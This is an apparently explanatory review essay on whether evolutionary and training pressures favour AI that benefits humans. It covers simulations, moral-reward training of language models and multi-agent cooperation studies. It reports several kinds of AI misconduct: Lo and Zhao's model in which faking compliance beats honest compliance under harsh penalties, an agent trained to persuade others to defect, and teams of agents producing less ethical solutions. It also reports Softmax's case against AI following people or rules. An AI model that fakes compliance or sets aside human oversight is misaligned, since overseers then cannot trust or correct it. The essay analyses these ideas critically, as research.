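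If mutations keep happening in a population of limited size, selfish farms will eventually exceed a third of it by chance, and selection will then spread them through the rest. Enforcers can also return by chance, but selection favors them only once they reach two-thirds.

Suppose that only one farm is replaced at a time, that mutations are very rare, and that they are equally likely in both directions. Chassang shows that a population of N farms then consists of enforcers for this fraction of the time in the long run:

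(1 − s)ᴺ⁻¹ / (1 + (1 − s)ᴺ⁻¹).

With s = 0.5 and N = 10, the numerator is 0.5⁹, or 1/512, so the fraction is 1/513, about 0.2 per cent. A lone selfish farm has a 2.6 per cent chance of taking over nine enforcers, compared with 0.005 per cent for a lone enforcer among nine selfish farms. The exponent is N − 1 because a takeover needs N − 1 steps, and sharing multiplies the enforcers' relative odds by 1 − s at each step.

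A smaller duty helps, but much less as the population grows. If enforcers gave humans only 10 per cent, they would hold a population of ten farms 28 per cent of the time, but a population of 100 farms only 0.003 per cent of the time.

These figures describe the very long run and can make enforcement look more fragile than it is. With 100 farms and s = 0.5, a lone selfish farm would take over a population of enforcers about once in 270 quadrillion attempts. The formula explains why selfishness has the advantage in the long run, but the rapid collapse in the simulation also required frequent mutations, which can change many farms at once.

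### A principle that waits for a majority

In the mathematical version, pragmatic enforcers avoid this disadvantage by behaving like selfish farms when they are outnumbered, trading with anyone and sending humans nothing. They start excluding others only once they make up at least half of the population, and start sharing only once their majority is large enough to make up for what they give away. If they will eventually give half, that majority must be at least two-thirds. They therefore never grow more slowly than selfish farms, and when mutations are very rare, the population consists entirely of pragmatic enforcers at least half of the time.

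Chassang argues that a principle can keep its meaning even if people apply it only when they can survive doing so. A charity that stops giving for a year to avoid bankruptcy may help more people in the end. But when pragmatic enforcers are in a minority, they would give nothing to the humans who depend on them, and those humans might find it hard to tell them from selfish farms. The language-model version is less extreme, since farms are still instructed to send 30 per cent when a partner won't commit to sharing.

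Chassang wrote the duty to share into the constitutions at the start, and the competition worked against it in all four versions. Someone who took the winning behaviour as a guide to AI values would conclude that AI should keep the beer. Like the punishment in Boyd and Richerson's model, the enforcement rules could just as well protect a useless duty, such as pouring half the beer down the drain.

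The simulation is more useful to a developer who already wants AI to benefit people and needs to know how that aim might survive. The results suggest that making agents selective about their partners could help, but only if agents can see one another's real principles and still need to trade. Chassang acknowledges that the method would fail if production became so concentrated that agents no longer needed partners.

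### When helping humans pays

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), humans have something to offer because they can choose which copies of an AI model to restore after a failure. All the copies share the same weights and infrastructure, so one failure can disable them together. An "aligned" copy spends a fraction c of its resources on helping humans, while a "self-directed" copy spends all of its resources on making more copies.

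Selection would favour helping humans only if humans directed their support towards the AI copies that helped them. If helping merely made humanity richer and better able to support AI in general, every AI lineage would benefit, but only the helpful ones would give anything up.

Suppose they do this perfectly, and failures occur with probability p in each generation of AI. If a lineage has a share f of aligned copies, only that share recovers from a failure. In a normal generation, the lineage's growth is proportional to 1 − fc. Its long-run growth therefore depends on

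p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − fc),

which is highest when f = p/c. If failures happen in 2 per cent of generations and helping costs 10 per cent of resources, selection favours a lineage in which a fifth of the copies help humans. The help works like insurance. A lineage with no aligned copies grows fastest in good times but dies out at the first failure.

Now let a be the probability that humans restore an aligned copy, and 1 − a the probability that they mistakenly restore a self-directed one. Let h be the AI's ability to restore itself, relative to what humans can do for it. The favoured share becomes

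f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − a + h)/(2a − 1),

or zero if this is negative. With the same p and c, it falls from 20 to about 15 per cent when humans are 95 per cent accurate, and reaches zero at about 86 per cent. Even if humans never make a mistake, it reaches zero once the AI can do about a fifth as much for itself as humans can do for it.

Humans could also reward aligned copies in normal times. If the reward is a fraction B of a copy's normal growth, selection favours full alignment when (2a − 1)B is at least c, where a is the accuracy of human rewards and c is the cost of alignment. Lo and Zhao compare this to Hamilton's rule, with accuracy in place of relatedness. At 90 per cent accuracy, a cost of 10 per cent requires a reward of at least 12.5 per cent.

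Humans may not keep checking how AI systems behave, because checking takes effort and people who don't bother can still benefit from the systems that others have checked. In Lo and Zhao's model, if everyone shares the benefits equally, selection eliminates the people who check. This part of the model seems less realistic than the rest, because a government could pay for checking through taxes. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that real human responses may depend on more complex institutions.

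Some alignment may also be too little. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned copies help the human population grow and self-directed copies harm it, more so as AI becomes more common. In one set of simulations, once AI was abundant, 32 per cent of copies had to be aligned for the human population to keep growing. A larger human population could restore more AI systems, which made alignment more worthwhile, but the number of AI systems was also growing. Alignment passed the required level within ten human generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 runs, which differed only in when the failures happened.

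Humans also cannot rely on punishing self-directed systems as harshly as possible. In one example, honest compliance reduces an AI's growth by 10 per cent, faking compliance reduces it by 15 per cent, and evaluators make mistakes 10 per cent of the time. Honest compliance is then the AI's best option only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. With a stronger penalty, faking is better for the AI because it avoids the risk of being punished by mistake.

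So selection can favour AI that benefits people, under conditions much like those Hume and Gauthier describe. The humans in this model are safer when the AI needs them and they can tell which systems have helped them. Anyone who can't restore an AI system has no such protection in the model. For instance, a lineage would gain nothing by treating animals well unless the people deciding which systems to restore cared about animals.

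## What happens when AI systems are trained on cooperation games?

Chassang gave the simulated farms a duty to share and let competition weaken it, but never retrained the language model that ran them. Other researchers train the models themselves on cooperation games. Some use a moral reward, which a model receives for acting on an ethical principle, either in addition to or instead of the reward for scoring points in the game. Others don't choose the values in advance and hope that good ones will emerge when agents have to get along with each other.

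A model trained on a cooperation game might learn a value, or it might only learn which move to make. Suppose a developer wants a model to care about the players' total points and trains it on a game where cooperating always raises the total. A model that only learns to cooperate will score as well as one that cares about the total. To find out which the model has learned, the developer has to test it on a game where defecting raises the total.

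### Writing the ethics into the reward

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small language model, on an iterated prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In each round, the prompt included the payoff table and both players' last moves, and the model chose between "action1" (cooperate) and "action2" (defect). The researchers didn't name the game in the prompt, and they told the model to choose the move that would score the most points, even when the training rewarded something else.

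The researchers compared four rewards. In the table, m is the model's score in a round and o is the other player's score.

| Type of reward | What the model earns for its move |
|---|---|
| **Game** | m |
| **Utilitarian** | m + o |
| **Deontological** | −3 if it defects after the other player cooperated, otherwise 0 |
| **Game plus deontological** | m − 3 if it defects after the other player cooperated, otherwise m |

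The utilitarian reward represents the view that we should maximise everyone's welfare, and the deontological reward represents duty-based ethics. The only duty here is not to defect against someone who has just cooperated. The model lost 6 points for any answer other than the two permitted actions.

With the combined reward, cooperating after the other player has cooperated earns 2 more than defecting, and defecting after the other player has defected earns 1 more than cooperating. A model that maximised this reward one round at a time would therefore copy the other player's last move, as tit for tat does. But it would do this because the designers set the penalty at 3. If they had set it below 1, the model would always defect.

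Tennant and colleagues trained the model against tit for tat and, separately, against another model that was also learning. With the game reward, the model learned to defect against tit for tat, even though cooperating earns more in a long match. This was probably because the reward for each move counted only that round's points.

The moral rewards worked much as intended. The model with the deontological reward almost stopped defecting against cooperators. It also learned to cooperate in general, although the reward did not depend on what it did after a defection. The utilitarian reward led to mutual cooperation with a tit-for-tat opponent. With the combined reward, the model cooperated and defected about equally often overall but learned not to defect against a cooperator. Results were similar when two models learned together, with slightly more defection under the utilitarian and combined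 rewards.

The researchers also trained some models on the game reward for 500 episodes, then switched them to a moral reward for another 500. In later tests, these models played much like those that had received a moral reward from the start. A developer could therefore use this method to correct a model that has already learned to be selfish, at least in this game.

### Did the models learn a value?

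Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other games, including the stag hunt and Chicken, with new names for the actions and an opponent that moved at random. The models trained on the deontological reward almost never defected against a player who had just cooperated. The rule requires this same behavior in every game, so the test can't show whether the models learned the value or only the move.

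The utilitarian reward allows a better test, because the way to maximise total points varies from game to game. In one of the new games, players had to defect to get the highest total. The model trained on the utilitarian reward still cooperated almost every time, regardless of the payoffs or its opponent's last move. In the training game, cooperating always adds 2 to the total, so the model never had to work out the total and seems to have learned just to cooperate.

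In another test, the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", and the model's behaviour changed. They concluded that it had learned fixed meanings for the two labels and couldn't reason with those meanings reversed. The trained models also tended to repeat their pattern of play on unrelated prompts that used the same labels but had no payoffs, especially if the prompt mentioned a game.

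An and Du (2026) argue in *MoralReason* that long training and the similarity between training and test games make it hard to show that models trained on games have generalised. They instead trained the model Qwen-3-4B on written moral dilemmas from a set of 680, rewarding both its choices and its reasoning. On dilemmas it had not seen, its alignment score (from 0 to 1) rose by 0.757 with utilitarian training and 0.450 with deontological training.

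Dilemmas vary more than payoff tables, so this is better evidence that a model can learn a principle. But the new dilemmas came from the same collection as the training ones, and another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, had labelled which choice each ethical theory favoured. The scores therefore partly measure how well the trained model learned to predict Claude Sonnet 4's interpretation of the theory.

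Neither team tries to show that the values in its study are the right ones. Tennant and colleagues chose two well-established ethical theories, and An and Du's method works with whichever theory a developer selects. The theories can also conflict. Against a persistent defector, the utilitarian reward is higher for cooperating, while the deontological reward is the same for either choice. Training can produce either behaviour, so a developer can't use it to decide which to prefer. But Tennant and colleagues give a good reason for writing values down as rewards. Anyone can read an explicit reward and object to it, whereas the values stay implicit when developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers.

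### Letting values emerge

Softmax, a company founded by Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin, takes the other approach. Its *Align to flourish* describes "organic alignment", in which individuals that depend on each other come to share the goal of helping their group flourish. The main example is the body, where liver cells and muscle cells do different jobs but both serve the organism. Softmax contrasts this with "hierarchical alignment", in which an AI follows a person or a set of rules. It argues that hierarchy works only until the person or the rules are wrong, and that such errors become more likely as the AI becomes smarter than whoever is in charge.

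Softmax plans to start with simple game-like worlds where small groups of agents learn to align with each other. Each successful group would then act as a single, more capable agent in a larger group, and so on until the agents could align with people in the same way.

In *Red Button, Blue Button*, an essay published by Softmax, Agarwal (2026) proposes a training method called reinforcement learning from social evolution. The essay begins with an online poll in which everyone presses a red or a blue button. If most people press blue, everyone lives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red live. AI models often chose blue when they answered quickly and red when they reasoned at length, though Agarwal warns that small changes in wording alter their answers.

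Agarwal argues that models pick up cooperative habits from human writing and from training as helpful assistants. Training on maths and coding problems then teaches them to ignore how a problem is framed and find the best action, treating everyone else's choice as fixed. Pressing red is the safe choice by that reasoning, but many people may die if only some follow it. Agarwal also argues that human values keep changing, so an AI should stay responsive to people and not be tied to what they wanted in 2026.

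The proposed remedy is based on how models learned to program. They learned by reading code, but became much more reliable once developers trained them on tasks where a computer could check the result. Agarwal thinks models need practice in worlds with real bargaining, reputations and broken trust, where they are rewarded for finding ways to keep cooperating that "survive contact with incentives".

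The comparison with coding has a weakness. A test can show that a program does what its author wanted, but a simulated society can show only that agents kept cooperating, not that their cooperation was worth having. Agents that rigged bids to take turns winning a city's road contracts would do well by this standard, even though they would be cooperating at the city's expense.

Agarwal admits that the record of evolved cooperation is "blotted". Bodies get cancer, and human societies have produced slavery, factory farming and the risk of nuclear war. Agarwal also accepts that a world of many AI agents could bring an arms race in deception and become hard to steer. Part of the case for going ahead is that such a world may be coming anyway. That possibility justifies studying how agents behave in groups, but not adopting the values that emerge.

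Critics have asked how agents trained in a simulation could be made to follow a developer's specification. Softmax's side replies that they couldn't, and that this is deliberate, because any fixed description of goodness will be wrong somewhere and a very powerful AI would follow it even when the result was disastrous. On this view, only an AI that sees itself as part of human civilisation, and chooses to care about it, would be safe. Critics also point out that human groups align organically and have still produced Stalin and Mao, and that AI agents might come to see people as parasites on the greater whole. The example of the body strengthens this last worry, since bodies routinely destroy cells they no longer need.

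Softmax has published little evidence on this question. *Writing*, its list of essays and research, has eight entries, and none of the descriptions mentions results from a training experiment. The company also runs online leagues in which people and their coding agents play multiplayer games. It says the cooperation and negotiation skills agents learn there carry over to the real world, but gives no data alongside the claim.

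The designers of these games partly determine which values emerge. In Cogs vs Clips, for example, Softmax gives each team a collective score to make cooperation essential. That is a sensible way to teach teamwork, but it means the designers have already decided what the agents should succeed at.

### One trained agent among four others

If cooperative agents can persuade others to cooperate, a developer may not need to train every agent. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with the Red-Black Game, a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five AI agents. Each team discusses its move and then votes. Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one team defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. The game lasts ten rounds, and the last counts ten times as much as an ordinary round.

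To train the cooperative agent, the researchers had a larger model, Kimi-K2, play 10,000 games in settings such as climate policy and vaccine sharing. They kept the examples where it cooperated and argued from the common good, whatever the other team had done, and discarded those that relied on retaliation. They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, to imitate the remaining examples. Axelrod advised players to answer defection with defection, one of the four traits he credited for tit for tat's success, but this agent learned to cooperate without that trait.

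In new settings, teams of five untrained Qwen agents cooperated in 24.8 per cent of rounds. Replacing one of them with the trained agent raised this to 62.2 per cent, and teams of five trained agents reached 95.6 per cent. The single trained agent had one vote in five, so it had to win over at least two teammates. Cooperation fell to 38 per cent when it could state its vote but not argue for it, so most of the effect came from persuasion.

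Some of the effect remained after untrained agents replaced the trained ones. In teams that had reached stable cooperation with three trained agents, the cooperation rate fell from 100 to 82.5 per cent after the replacement. But the untrained agents could still see how the previous round had gone, so they may have been continuing a successful pattern without having adopted the norm.

The researchers next moved the model to Sugarscape, a simulated world where 100 agents need both sugar and spice and must trade to survive. After agreeing to a trade, either side can break its promise. A population of trained agents completed 91.5 per cent of its trades, and a population of untrained agents completed 21.6 per cent, although the prompts told both to be selfish. This comparison doesn't show cooperation spreading, because every agent in the first population had been trained.

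In a separate test that mixed trained and untrained agents, the untrained agents completed 35 per cent of the trades they attempted with each other when there were no trained agents, 30 per cent when two-fifths of the population was trained and 38 per cent when half was. Agents in Sugarscape talk in pairs, so a trained agent can't address a whole team at once.

The move to Sugarscape is still better evidence of a general disposition than Tennant and colleagues' transfer tests. The new world had different actions, and the trained agents kept their promises despite instructions to exploit others. But cooperation had high payoffs in both worlds, so the experiments don't show what the agents would do if their cooperation hurt someone outside the group. Hsing and colleagues acknowledge that spreading cooperation isn't good if the norm itself is harmful.

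They also trained an agent to argue for defection. It cut cooperation from 62 to 13 per cent when placed among untrained agents running Llama, another model. So persuasion can spread bad dispositions as well as good ones.

### Which dispositions survived?

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, put language-model agents in a simulated hunter-gatherer society. The agents can gather plants, hunt together, share food, rob, fight and have children. Each has one of four dispositions: universal agents help everyone, reciprocal agents help those who help them in return, kin-focused agents help their families, and selfish agents help nobody.

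Each run began with two agents of each type. The table shows how many runs ended with at least one agent of a given type alive after 80 steps. More than one type could survive the same run.

| Environment | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, visible dispositions | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk before acting | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
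| Hidden dispositions | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

When food was plentiful, kin-focused agents accepted help from universal agents and gave what they had left to their own families. Reciprocal agents did well when food was scarce by hunting with reliable partners and excluding free-riders. They sometimes mistook cooperators for selfish agents when dispositions were hidden. Universal agents avoided this problem because they helped everyone and gave nobody reason to mistake them for enemies.

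Most environments had only four runs, so the difference between three survivals and two is a single run. The project page, *Investigating Moral Evolution via LLM-based Agent Simulation* (2026), also differs from the published table. It lists universal agents as the winners when there is less time to talk and reports that reciprocal agents die out when dispositions are hidden. In the table, reciprocal agents survived more often than universal ones when there was less time to talk, and they survived in half the runs when dispositions were hidden.

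The poor results for selfishness depend partly on how the researchers defined it. Newborns are weak and usually need their parents to feed them, but selfish agents don't look after their children. A selfish agent that fed its children might have done much better, though it would then have been hard to distinguish from a kin-focused one.

No agent in this simulation learned any values or moves. The researchers assigned the dispositions in prompts, and children inherited them unchanged. Selection only determined which prompts remained in use. Zhou and colleagues say that their findings can be read as support for the idea that morality benefits people, but they warn against treating the failures of moral agents as evidence that it doesn't. They are right that the modern world differs greatly from a hunter-gatherer society, and this difference is an equally good reason to be cautious about treating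 the successes of moral agents as evidence that morality does benefit people.

### When doing right costs points

Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, studied nine models without training them further. The models played the prisoner's dilemma and a game in which players contribute to a common fund, sometimes described in neutral terms and sometimes set in a story where defecting was plainly wrong. In one story, two companies develop rival AI models, and each can gain an advantage by training on data that violates users' privacy. In another, business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings honestly. In the third, companies can save money by making a cleaning product that harms the environment.

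The share of moral choices in these stories ranged from 7.9 per cent for Qwen-3-235B to 76.3 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. Every model cooperated more in the stories than in the neutral games, with GPT-4o, for instance, going from 20 to 68 per cent. This suggests the models responded to what their actions meant and not only to the payoffs. But the response was often weak, and all the models behaved less morally when low earnings could end the game early.

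Most models behaved best in the contract story, where cheating harms the other player, and worst in the privacy story, where it harms users who aren't playing. The researchers suggest this may be because the players are partners in the first story and competitors in the second.

The researchers decided which choice counted as moral when they wrote the stories. Few people would disagree that keeping contracts and respecting privacy are moral, but our reasons have nothing to do with how those choices score in a prisoner's dilemma.

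AI companies have since released much more capable models, which may behave differently. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) raise a different concern in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*. They compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks, some of them set in a consultancy, and found that the teams were better at achieving business goals but produced less ethical solutions. This suggests that agents that behave well individually may not behave well as a team, though it doesn't show how newer models would score in Backmann and colleagues' games.

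### Trained alone, released among others

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that the usual way of training AI prepares it badly for living with others. Four of the five authors work at Google DeepMind. "Solipsistic" here means that developers train a system as if the world were a fixed source of feedback. The training text, the model that scores its answers and the tests it must pass don't change in response to what the system does.

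Once an AI system is in use, people, institutions and other AI systems respond to it. In one of the paper's examples, rival AI booking agents reserve restaurant tables their users may not need. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and prices rise, until tables stand empty while hundreds of people can't get one. This happens even though each system does exactly what its developer asked. The more a system exploits a pattern in past behaviour, the more reason others have to change that behaviour, so the system tends to undermine its own success.

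Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to predict how everyone would respond, because its release would create situations with no precedent in its data and people would also react to its predictions. Even if its forecasts were perfect, people in open societies would still expect to be able to challenge decisions that affect them.

They also reject the idea that competition will produce cooperative AI without anyone designing for it. They accept that selection can favour cooperation, but only if partners meet repeatedly and can recognise each other, build reputations, and punish cheats before they do too much damage. AI agents are often anonymous, and their owners can retrain them or operate them through shell companies.

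This is a good argument against expecting cooperation to appear by default, but it is less convincing as a prediction that AI trained on fixed data won't cooperate. Hsing and colleagues trained their agent on a fixed set of examples, and it still persuaded teammates it had never met. Trivedi and colleagues could reply that those teammates were not trying to exploit the agent, and that nobody retrained them in response to it, as competitors in a real market would.

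Training agents among other learners isn't a reliable solution either. In *Sociodynamics of Reinforcement Learning*, Bouteiller et al. (2026) simulated populations of 200,000 learning agents and found that agents that account for how others are learning promoted cooperation in the stag hunt but delayed it in Hawk-Dove, a game of the same type as Chicken.

Trivedi and colleagues instead want developers to test systems against opponents that adapt, design rules and institutions for AI agents, and protect people's ability to make their own decisions. They define cooperation as the process by which a society selects beneficial arrangements and avoids harmful ones, so price-fixing that hurts customers wouldn't count, even if it lasted for years. Someone has to decide which arrangements are beneficial, and Trivedi and colleagues want the people affected to have a say rather than leaving that to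 selection. They defend this partly on practical grounds, because people resist or abandon arrangements they see as illegitimate. That argument only supports consulting people who are able to resist, so the case for consulting everyone else has to rest on what we owe them.
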